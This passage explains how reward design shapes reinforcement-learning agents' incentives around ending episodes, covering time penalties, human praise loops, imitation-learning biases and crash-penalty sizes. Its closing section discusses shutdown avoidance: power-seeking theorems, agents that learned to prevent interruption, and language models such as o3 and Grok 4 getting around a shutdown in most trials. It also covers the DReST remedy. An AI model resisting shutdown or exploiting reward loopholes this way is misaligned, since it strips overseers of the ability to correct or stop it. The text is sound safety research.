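If they kept the same rewards, as this account suggests, the early policy was probably not optimal. A wolf that reliably catches a sheep in 20 seconds scores 8, and even one that needs 100 seconds scores 0, which is still better than −1. The wolf therefore failed mainly because of its training, much like Jueng's agent, which kept walking into the pit worth +5. The evidence is thin, though, because it is only one designer's explanation and includes no catch rates.

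Longer training could have helped because some chases are easy. When a sheep is only five seconds away, even a small chance of catching it makes the chase better than running into the rock. A wolf that still makes some random moves can learn these short chases first. Bootstrapping then raises the value of positions a little farther from the sheep, so the wolf gradually learns to start longer chases.

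*Specification gaming* usually means behaviour that satisfies the stated objective but defeats the designer's purpose. The list *Specification gaming examples in AI* reserves the term for clear hacks, "not just suboptimal solutions". By that standard, the wolf's behaviour isn't specification gaming, because a better hunter would have earned more under the same rewards.

The rewards still made the wolf more likely to run into the rock. A rock penalty above 6 would have made hitting the rock worse than chasing sheep for the full 60 seconds and catching none. The designers could also have removed the time penalty until the wolf had learned to hunt. Either change might have saved training time, although the original rewards already favoured catching sheep.

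### A small grid with two exits

In other tasks, the best policy is to end the episode quickly, even if the ending is bad. A well-known example comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. It starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time.

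The agent also receives a fixed reward on every step until it leaves. There is no discounting. The best policy changes with the size of that reward:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Go to the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1, at the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Go to +1 but never risk slipping into −1 |
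| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

Russell and Norvig note that six other policies are best for other values of the step reward. In their standard example, the reward is −0.04 per step, and the best policy is cautious but accepts a small risk.

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives the best move in every square. In the square two to the right of the start, an agent that loses 2 per step continues along the bottom row toward the −1 exit. If it loses 0.2 per step, it turns up and passes the −1 exit to reach +1. If it loses 0.04 per step, it turns back and takes the long way around the wall.

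At −0.01 per step, an agent standing next to the −1 exit pushes against the wall on the opposite side. It usually stays where it is, and if it slips, it can only move up or down, so it can't fall into the exit. The penalty for each failed attempt is so small that waiting for a lucky slip is worthwhile.

With a positive step reward, the agent can collect an infinite total by never leaving. It only has to avoid the exits when it is next to one. Even taking the +1 exit lowers its total, because the agent stops collecting step rewards once it leaves.

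These policies come from solving the grid exactly, so hurrying into the −1 exit is the agent's best choice, not a failure to learn. The same would be true of the wolf only if hitting the rock were better than hunting even for a skilled wolf. If the wolf could always catch a sheep in 20 seconds, the time penalty would have to exceed 0.55 per second for the rock to be the best option.

Without discounting, a negative step reward encourages the agent to end the episode, and a positive one encourages it to keep going. Which ending it accepts and how much risk it takes depend on the size of the reward. Discounting weakens this rule because it makes the value of staying forever finite. With γ = 0.99 and +0.005 per step, staying forever is worth only 0.5, so the agent should still head for the +1 exit.

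### Human trainers who give too much praise

People who give rewards by hand can unintentionally create a positive step reward. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents that learn from a person who watches them and presses one key for +1 and another for −1. In earlier experiments with Tetris and the mountain car task, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive rewards.

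This causes trouble if reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each of the 19 moves on the shortest route to a goal. With γ = 0.99, the trip is worth about 17. If the agent can walk in a loop that averages 0.5 per step, looping forever is worth 50. The trainer would have to give about 39 extra points at the goal to make the direct route better. With γ = 0.7, the direct route is better without extra points, at 3.3 against 1.7.

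Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. They first looked for its effects in mountain car, where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They built a separate model of each of 19 trainers' feedback and used each model's predictions to reward new agents, with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Episodes stopped after 400 steps. With γ = 1, the agents ended up performing as badly as possible under all 19 models, and with γ = 0.99 they did so under 18.

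The agents with γ = 1 often did well at first and then stopped reaching the goal as training continued. They also collected more predicted reward than the successful agents with γ = 0. Longer training made these agents worse because their rewards favoured driving in circles, whereas it helped the wolf because its rewards favoured catching sheep.

The trainers had worked with agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to agents that also counted future reward. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people trained a simulated robot live with one of five discount factors. The robot had to cross a 30-square grid to find water 19 moves away. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained.

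Success fell as the discount factor rose. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's rewards contained at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who gave mostly negative rewards, half had created one. Trainers did adapt somewhat, and most gave more negative than positive reward when γ was 0.99 or 1. One trainer with γ = 0.9 complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

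To remedy this, Knox and Stone let the task continue after the goal. The robot returned to the start, and the rewards it earned from then on counted toward the value of reaching the water, so finishing no longer meant giving up future praise. In a new experiment with 107 trainers, success was similar for all discount factors below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest share of robots that reached the water all five times.

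The far-sighted robots also seemed to learn where the water was, not just one route to it. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99 found another way. Only one of 14 did with γ = 0.9, and none did with lower values.

This success depended on a planning method that repeatedly updated the value of every square. A more practical method, which mostly updated squares near the robot, did worse even when the task continued. The median robot took 250 steps to first find the water, compared with 70 under full planning. Knox and Stone suspect that the positive rewards discouraged exploration, much as the +1 reward for balancing a pole does.

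### A step reward hidden in imitation learning

Imitation learning is meant to avoid hand-written rewards by having an agent copy recordings of an expert. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that a popular family of these methods accidentally introduces a step reward or time penalty. The methods train a network called a discriminator to estimate the probability D that a given move came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent earns more reward for moves with a higher D.

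Several formulas turn D into a reward:

| Reward for a move | Sign | Effect on episode length |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Favours long episodes |
| log D | Never positive | Favours short episodes |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | Favours short episodes early in training |

The last formula is mostly negative at first because the discriminator easily distinguishes a beginner from an expert. The agent can then gain by ending the episode early, before it has learned to imitate anything. In each case the bias arises because the algorithm assigns zero reward to everything after the episode ends.

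Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states in a row, the last of which is the goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent moves to the second state, goes back once, and then follows the expert's route. With an ideal discriminator, the step back earns a reward of zero because the expert never takes it. With the first formula and natural logarithms, each move to the second state earns 0.69 and the move to the goal earns 1.10.

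With γ = 0.99, the agent earns 1.78 on the expert's route and 2.44 on the detour. The detour earns more because the agent repeats a move that looks like the expert's, even though it has to make a move unlike the expert's to do so. The expert's route earns more only if γ is below about 0.73.

The hidden step reward can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested an untrained discriminator that always returned 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and learned nothing from the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000 on Hopper, the one-legged robot. That was roughly a third of the expert's score, but higher than the score of an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. A good score on a task that rewards staying upright is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned what the expert was doing.

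Their correction adds an extra state that the agent enters after a real termination and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. If experts finish the task and stop, the state appears in their recordings and gets a good reward. It gets a poor reward if the agent falls over but the experts never do, because it then appears only in the agent's records.

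If the agent in the three-state example already copies the expert perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, so the first formula gives 0.69 on every step, including those after the goal. Going back once replaces one of those rewards with zero, so the detour no longer increases the total reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the full method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset. With the always-positive reward and no reward for the end state, the arm failed completely to imitate them. The corrected method learned quickly, but its published algorithm also uses the reward formula that can be positive or negative, so rewarding the end state may not explain all of the improvement.

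Both remedies replace the value of zero that the algorithm had assigned to the end of an episode. Knox and Stone assign it the value of starting again, while Kostrikov and colleagues have the discriminator learn its value.

### Time penalties in a maze

A more recent study warns about time penalties but doesn't test the danger directly. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) wanted robots to finish tasks faster than the people who demonstrated them. Their robots earn rewards for progress, measured by a network that estimates how close they are to the goal. The researchers argue against using a time penalty to make the robots hurry, partly because it encourages them to fail quickly if failure ends the episode. They also argue that the penalty treats useful and wasted steps alike, and that its size is hard to choose while the progress reward is still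 changing.

What they measured was the average episode length in a maze:

| Method | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Progress reward alone | 112 |
| With a penalty of 0.001 per step | 112 |
| With a penalty of 0.01 per step | 111 |
| With a penalty of 0.1 per step | 119 |
| The researchers' own method | 101 |

The penalties did little to speed up the robot, and the largest one apparently slowed it down. But failed episodes in these experiments ran to the time limit, which was 400 steps in the maze. The robot had no way to fail quickly, so the results neither support nor contradict that part of the argument.

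A trap that ended the episode would have been a direct test. The progress rewards over a whole trip total at most about 1, while a penalty of 0.1 per step over 112 steps subtracts 11.2. Without discounting, a robot that reached the goal would score about −10, and one that walked into a trap ten steps away would score about −1. With the 0.001 penalty, reaching the goal would score about 0.9, which is more than the robot would get by walking into the trap.

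## Driving agents and the size of the crash penalty

If a time penalty makes it worthwhile for a robot to walk into a trap, the designer can add a penalty for the trap. The size needed depends on the agent's other rewards. When only survival is rewarded and there is no time limit, the ratio of penalty to step reward does not affect the best policy. A self-driving car is also rewarded for getting somewhere, but it can avoid nearly all risk by staying parked. The size of the crash penalty therefore determines how much risk the car should accept in order to drive.

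### Nineteen published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving. They included all they could find from the top robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues devoted to driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study. Only one of the ten gave its full reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the authors for the missing details.

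The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine testable rewards gave the crash a higher score. The tenth paper's reward couldn't be tested because collisions were impossible in its task. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

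A reward for driving through a roundabout shows how this happens. Every tenth of a second, the car loses 0.1 points and gains up to 5 for its speed, with the full 5 given at 5 metres per second. The penalty is 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. At the best speed, the collision penalty cancels only the points earned in about 0.2 seconds of driving. On a 125-metre route, the length Knox and colleagues assumed, the car scores 601.5 if it crashes halfway, −50 if it stays parked until time runs out, and 1,225 if it arrives.

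Arriving scores highest, so a car that can drive perfectly has no reason to crash. But most of the loss from a halfway crash is the 612.5 points the car would have earned on the rest of the route. Near the end, little is left to earn, and the car loses only about 11 points by crashing. Without discounting, it loses the same amount by waiting 11 seconds for a gap in traffic. The car should therefore take more risks as it gets closer to its destination, which is surely not what the designers wanted.

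### The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same

The other two rewards rank the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and parking have the same average score:

score if parked = p × (score if it arrives) + (1 − p) × (score if it crashes)

One of the two is for a car crossing an intersection. It loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that the crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres. The time limit is 20 seconds. The three scores are:

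- Arriving takes 20 steps, so the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Crashing halfway takes 10 steps, so the score is −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Staying parked takes 100 steps, so the score is −1.

Solving for p gives 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. At that rate, the car completes 5.06 crossings for every crash. Adding the half crossing that ends in the crash gives 5.56 crossings of 20 metres, or 0.11 km per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 200 metres should drive rather than stay parked.

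The other reward, for driving among pedestrians, has an indifference point of about 1 km per collision. Its collision penalty is about 2,300 at typical speed, more than 200 times the intersection penalty, but the distance at its indifference point is only about nine times as long. A car that stays parked in this task loses 120 points before time runs out, so it has much more to gain by driving than a car at the intersection. We can therefore judge the size of a penalty, such as the −1,000 in the fish study, only against what the agent gains by taking risks.

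Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crash rates for American drivers, using an estimate that drunk driving multiplies the risk by 37. None of the nine rewards required the car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the pedestrian reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score higher by driving than by parking. These ratios imply roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one.

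The comparison is rough, because crossing an intersection is more dangerous than driving an average 20 metres of road, and police never hear about many minor collisions. But correcting for such differences would not close the gap. Each successful crossing gains 1.8 points over staying parked, and 2,000 km is equivalent to 100,000 crossings, so the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to match the drunk teenager, and almost 7 million to match the sober one.

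The time limit matters too. The intersection study set it at 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. If crossing still takes 4 seconds, the parked car scores −3, and the indifference point falls to one crash every 47 metres. With a limit above about 200 seconds, even a certain crash would score higher than staying parked.

These calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. They also describe what the rewards favour and don't measure how often the trained cars crashed. Knox and colleagues suggest putting the penalty on a firmer basis by expressing every term of the reward in money. Governments already put a money value on risks to life. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per death prevented.

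### When a finite penalty makes the best policy safe

A much smaller penalty can be enough if outcomes are predictable and the agent has a completely safe option. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls a state viable if some policy can avoid failure forever from there. A car 10 metres behind a stopped truck is viable at walking pace but not at motorway speed, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

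Their theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that rewards are bounded and discounted, and that failure follows within a fixed time T once the agent leaves the viable states. Under these assumptions, if the penalty is above some finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state and collects as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the best policy, because that policy never incurs it.

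The threshold is roughly the most the agent could earn before failing, minus the value of the worst viable state, all divided by γ^T, so the penalty must grow exponentially with T, the delay before failure.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, which takes up to 5 seconds. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second while it falls and receives the penalty when it hits the floor. Each second of delay reduces a reward's weight to 37% of what it was. The penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one second, 13.7 if it takes two, and 295 if it takes five. A penalty of about 1 is enough if the designer applies it at the edge instead of the floor. Penalizing the first event after which failure is unavoidable therefore helps, if the designer can identify that event.

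Other reward terms also affect the threshold. In a simulation of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any positive penalty was enough when the only other reward was for reaching the target orbit and staying there. When the satellite instead earned a reward for being near the right distance, whatever its speed, the threshold was 111, because the satellite could collect this reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. With a reward that penalized speed and thruster use, the threshold was 136, because the satellite was penalized even in some safe positions.

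### A bound worked out with numbers

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a bound that is easier to calculate. They too assume predictable outcomes, and that any unsafe move leads to failure within H steps. After failure, the agent loses C on every step forever. The best policy is safe if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for an ordinary step. The proof compares two extremes. An agent that makes an unsafe move earns at most r_max per step for H steps, then pays C forever. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min per step forever. The bound makes the first total lower than the second.

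A single penalty P paid at the moment of failure has the same effect if P = C/(1 − γ). Suppose a car makes ten decisions per second, earns between 0 and 1 per step, and needs two seconds to brake, so H is 20. With γ = 0.99, γ^20 is 0.818. C must then exceed 1/0.818 − 1, or 0.223, and P must exceed 22.3. The table gives the single penalty for other values:

| Steps from unsafe move to failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.998 |
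|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 72.3 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65.3 | 52.6 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 | 111 |

When the discount factor γ is close to 1, the penalty only has to be a little larger than H, the most the car can earn before it crashes, but at γ = 0.9 discounting reduces the weight of a distant crash so much that the penalty has to be enormous.

A time penalty raises the bound. If rewards range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the required crash penalty for H = 20 and γ = 0.99 rises from 22.3 to about 145, because an agent that stays safe might now receive −1 per step forever. The bound covers the worst case, so a smaller crash penalty may be enough in a particular task.

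### Why small risks need large penalties

The bound of 22.3 is far below the 180,000 that the intersection reward would need, mainly because an unsafe move on a real road only sometimes causes a crash. In a predictable world, an unsafe move always leads to failure, so the penalty counts almost in full. On a real road, pulling out a little early might raise the chance of a crash by 1 in 100,000. That lowers the expected reward by only a hundred-thousandth of the penalty, so the penalty has to be very large to outweigh even a small gain.

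Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes, but it doesn't yield a usable penalty. They call an action unacceptable if the probability of eventual failure is at least p even with the best play afterwards. They assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula requires qγ^H to be greater than p, but they note that q can't exceed p, so the condition never holds.

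Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty is also a poor way to aim for a chosen level of risk. In their example, an agent can stay where it is or take a rewarding action that leads to failure. Under their limit on discounted risk, the best policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty instead of a limit, the best policy is to always take the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never take it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so no penalty makes the 10% policy better than all the others.

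### What a very large penalty does to training

A penalty far above the threshold leaves the best policy unchanged in theory, but it can prevent training from finding that policy. Under the original intersection reward, a car that crashes in more than 16.5% of crossings scores better by staying parked. With a penalty of 180,000, driving is worthwhile only if the car crashes less than once in 100,000 crossings. A car that is just starting to learn crashes more often than that, so it learns to stay parked and gets no more practice at driving.

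Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't think it justifies a permanently small penalty. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive fairly well, or with a small penalty that rises to its full value as the agent improves. The eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had all adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily. That may help explain the small penalties, since a penalty small enough to keep a beginner driving can be far too lenient for a skilled driver.

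Large penalties also make value estimates noisy. Suppose the penalty is 180,000 and the car crashes once in 100,000 crossings. Crashes lower its average score by 1.8 per crossing, but nearly every batch of training experience contains no crash, and a batch with one gives an average that is far too low. The standard deviation is about 570 points per crossing, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 32 million crossings.

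If a neural network estimates the values of positions, a huge crash penalty can also lower its estimates for safe positions nearby. Massiani and colleagues note that their guarantee no longer holds for approximate values. They warn, without testing this, that very large penalties may lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

Thomas and colleagues did vary the penalty in experiments with simulated robots. Their algorithm learns to predict the robot's movements, then projects ten steps ahead from situations the robot has already been in. Failures in these projections also incur the penalty, so the robot can learn to avoid some falls without experiencing them first. The researchers removed the survival bonus from the robots' usual rewards, leaving only a reward for forward movement and a small deduction for effort.

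Larger fixed values of C led to substantially fewer safety violations during training, but the robot's reward rose more slowly. When the algorithm instead set C with a formula based on the range of rewards seen so far, it earned at least as much reward as four methods that don't predict movements, with a fraction of the violations.

### Violations that shorten the future

Another approach is to treat safety as a constraint. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which the worked example of the chase introduced, does this by making violations reduce the future the agent can count on. The designer gives each step a violation score c, such as how far a car is over the speed limit, and calculates

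α = e^(−λc)

Here λ sets how strict the rule is. α is 1 when there is no violation and falls toward 0 as the violation gets worse. The algorithm multiplies both the reward for the step and the discount factor by α. This treats α as the probability of surviving the step, although the simulation continues.

If an agent earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, its discounted future reward is 100. With λ = 0.2, a single violation of size 1 gives an α of 0.82 and reduces that value to 82. Violating the limit on every step reduces it to 4.3. The agent loses a share of whatever it would have earned, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty in points, and doubling all the rewards doubles the loss.

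This has the same weakness as the roundabout reward, since a violation barely affects an agent that has little reward left to earn. Rewards also can't be negative, because a violation would then shrink the agent's future losses and the agent could benefit from causing one, as the wolf did from hitting the rock.

The full method adjusts the survival bonus to reach a chosen survival probability, but in the main experiments, on simulated people with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, the researchers set this bonus to zero. The reward was 1 minus a measure of effort, so it already contained a step reward. Violations included walking at the wrong speed, hitting the ground too hard and straining the joints. The researchers raised λ gradually from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps, which resembles Knox and colleagues' suggestion of starting with a small penalty.

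They compared the method with Effort Weight Adaptation, which adjusts the penalty for effort during training, by measuring how much of the walking cycle fell close to recordings of real people. Over three runs per model, the two methods' best scores were within two percentage points of each other on all three models. On the 90-muscle model, the new method reached its best score after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the older one, and its training was steadier.

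The researchers also tried two versions of the method on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with limits on total violations. Both versions greatly reduced violations compared with an unconstrained agent and still earned competitive rewards. One had the best overall balance of reward and violations of the methods tested, including four designed for such limits. But in CarButton, where a small simulated car must press buttons, agents trained with fixed values of λ either exceeded the violation limit or lost most of the reward. In PointGoal, neither version met the limit after a million steps, though one did after three million.

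Limiting total violations is different from requiring a certain chance of survival. Suppose one policy always commits 10 violations, while another commits 1,000 in one run out of 100 and none in the rest. Both average 10, but with λ = 0.2 the first has a survival probability of about 14% and the second 99%. Survival is the better measure if a violation is like a fatal crash, since nothing after it matters. The total is better for something like fuel use or radiation exposure.

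The method does not guarantee that an agent will avoid any particular dangerous action. With a fixed survival bonus, it is an ordinary reward-maximisation problem, so it has the same difficulty that Massiani and colleagues found in aiming for a chosen level of risk. The main comparisons did not include a well-chosen fixed penalty. Testing one would be useful because Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which penalties outperformed constrained methods such as CPO, one of the four in the Safety Gymnasium comparison.

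## Agents trained not to care how long they run

Most of the agents in the earlier sections were supposed to delay the end of an episode. People also need to be able to end one by switching an AI system off. Shutdown affects the agent's return in the same way as capture without a penalty, because no reward can follow. But designers don't want an agent to avoid its off switch as an evader avoids its pursuer, because that would make the agent hard to correct.

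### Why an agent would avoid its off switch

An agent with a step reward earns less if an operator switches it off early, and so does an agent rewarded for any other work that takes time. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel, takes 20 steps per parcel and has a working day of 500 steps. If an operator switches it off at step 100, it delivers 5 parcels. If it first spends 20 steps blocking the switch, it delivers 24. Blocking the switch is therefore the best policy, even though the robot is rewarded only for delivering parcels.

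Enough discounting can remove this incentive. With γ = 0.99, blocking the switch is still better, worth about 3.6 compared with about 2.8 for leaving it alone. With γ = 0.9, the robot does better to start delivering at once. The incentive reverses if the net reward for continuing is negative, as it was for the wolf that ran into a rock.

### Pac-Man without the score

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies how common this incentive is across all possible reward functions. One example keeps the movement rules of the video game Pac-Man but discards its score, so any state can have any reward, including the "game over" screen, where the player stays forever after dying. In this example, going left gets the player killed by a ghost, while the other directions lead to thousands of places where the player could end up. Most reward functions make it best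 not to go left, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

"Most" here means most of the versions of a reward function produced by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. The theorem compares how many of these versions favour each option. For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off permanently or settle in either of two rooms, and the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step in some order. Switching off is best in two of the six possible orders. With 1,000 rooms and all rewards different, it is best in one of every 1,001 orders.

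In general, if an agent can reach at least two states where it can remain forever, then for any one of them, at least as many shuffled reward functions favour ending up elsewhere as favour staying there. If it can reach at least three, a larger number favour ending up elsewhere than staying. The agent can leave an ordinary state of this kind for another, but it can't leave the off state. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

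The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can observe which one it is in. It also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy for its average reward over an endless run, so rewards it collects on the way to its final state don't matter. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that covers every discount factor, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

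Counting shuffled reward functions also doesn't predict which one a designer will choose. Some shuffled versions give a large reward for every step the agent spends switched off, whereas ordinary training gives zero. If the off state is worth zero, shutdown is best only when the agent can't settle anywhere with a positive average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but argue that it may be hard to find one without the incentive to avoid shutdown.

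Avoiding shutdown does not necessarily mean taking control from people, either. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this conjecture needs further argument, for instance that the agent would have to disempower humanity to prevent shutdown.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

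The most important limitation is that training rarely finds an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a parameter such as the reward function can redirect the agent toward different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the prediction to learned policies only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

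*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or go on to other new states. It assumes that the agent has learned a reward function that fits its training, and that all such functions are equally likely. Suppose one of them makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the agent gets more reward under this second function by staying on. If there are many states the agent can keep returning to, most of the possible reward functions favour staying on.

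Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that training does affect behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. This is a strong objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely, but it doesn't settle what an agent will learn about shutdown, particularly if its training included no shutdown requests.

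Experiments show that training can lead agents to resist interruption. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 grid experiment in which an agent trained with a form of deep Q-learning let people interrupt it, while one trained with A2C, a method related to PPO, learned to prevent the interruption.

Thorstad discusses a more recent experiment, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. At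 least some of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions, with the models putting the unfinished task first.

### A reward that falls with repetition

One possible remedy is to give the agent credit at shutdown for everything it would have earned by continuing. This is similar to treating shutdown as a truncation and bootstrapping. But Thornley and colleagues point out that an agent compensated this way would act as though shutdown were impossible, so it would have no reason to keep its off switch working.

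One proposal is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. The aim is an agent that chooses at random between a short run and a long one, but always does its task as well as possible in the time it has.

The reward for this is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment, collecting coins, and can't tell which run it is on. On run i, a coin of value c gives a reward of

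λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the main experiment
- N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one
- k is the number of lengths available
- m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length

If the agent had used every length equally often, N would average (i − 1)/k and the first factor would be close to 1. The factor is below 1 for lengths the agent has used more often than this and above 1 for lengths it has used less often. Dividing by m prevents long runs from earning a higher reward just because they offer more coins.

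Suppose there are two lengths and the agent always collects the most valuable coins it can. The first run gives a reward of 1. The second gives 0.9^0.5, or 0.95, if the agent repeats the first length, and 0.9^−0.5, or 1.05, if it switches. An agent that always picks the same length therefore earns 1.95 over two runs, while one that picks at random with equal chances earns slightly more than 2 on average. The difference is much greater over a series of 64 runs, the number used in the main experiment:

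| How the agent chooses | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 18.8 |
| One length 90% of the time | 53.4 |
| Each length half the time | 66.9 |

The agent must not be able to count its runs. If it could, it would earn a total reward of about 102 by choosing the short length 32 times and then the long one 32 times, because the long length, after going unchosen for 32 runs, would start at 5.4 times the normal reward. An agent that can't count has to use the same probabilities on every run. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy then chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

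### Results on a small grid

In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to each coin's value. They used REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, because standard Q-learning can't learn to choose at random in fixed proportions.

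They measured two things. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each of two lengths half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The averages after 131,072 runs were:

| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |
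| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |

The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. Both kinds of agent needed about the same number of runs to learn their policies.

A designer may not know m, the most an agent could earn in a given time. Thornley and colleagues tried leaving m out on a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A neutrality of 0.5 means choosing one length 89% of the time, so a rough estimate of m is enough for some mixing, though not for an even split. A smaller λ would push the agent harder toward mixing, but it can produce very large rewards for rarely chosen lengths, which make training unstable.

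### From random choices to leaving the switch alone

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses lengths at random wouldn't also resist shutdown at random, because outside a simple grid no action fixes the length of a run. Resisting only changes the probabilities of different lengths, and it usually takes time or other resources.

They compare this to an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your flavour. If you don't care which flavour you get, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent that doesn't care how long it runs shouldn't give up reward to change its chances of a longer run.

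Suppose resisting costs a robot 1 point but makes an early shutdown much less likely:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Reward if shut down early | Reward if shut down late | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 90% | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Resist | 10% | 9 | 29 | 27 |

An ordinary agent resists because its average reward rises from 12 to 27. A neutral agent compares the rewards separately for each run length and leaves the switch alone, because resisting earns less at both lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger form of this rule, in which the agent adds up the rewards for the different lengths and ignores their probabilities. Here the total is 40 for leaving the switch alone and 38 for resisting.

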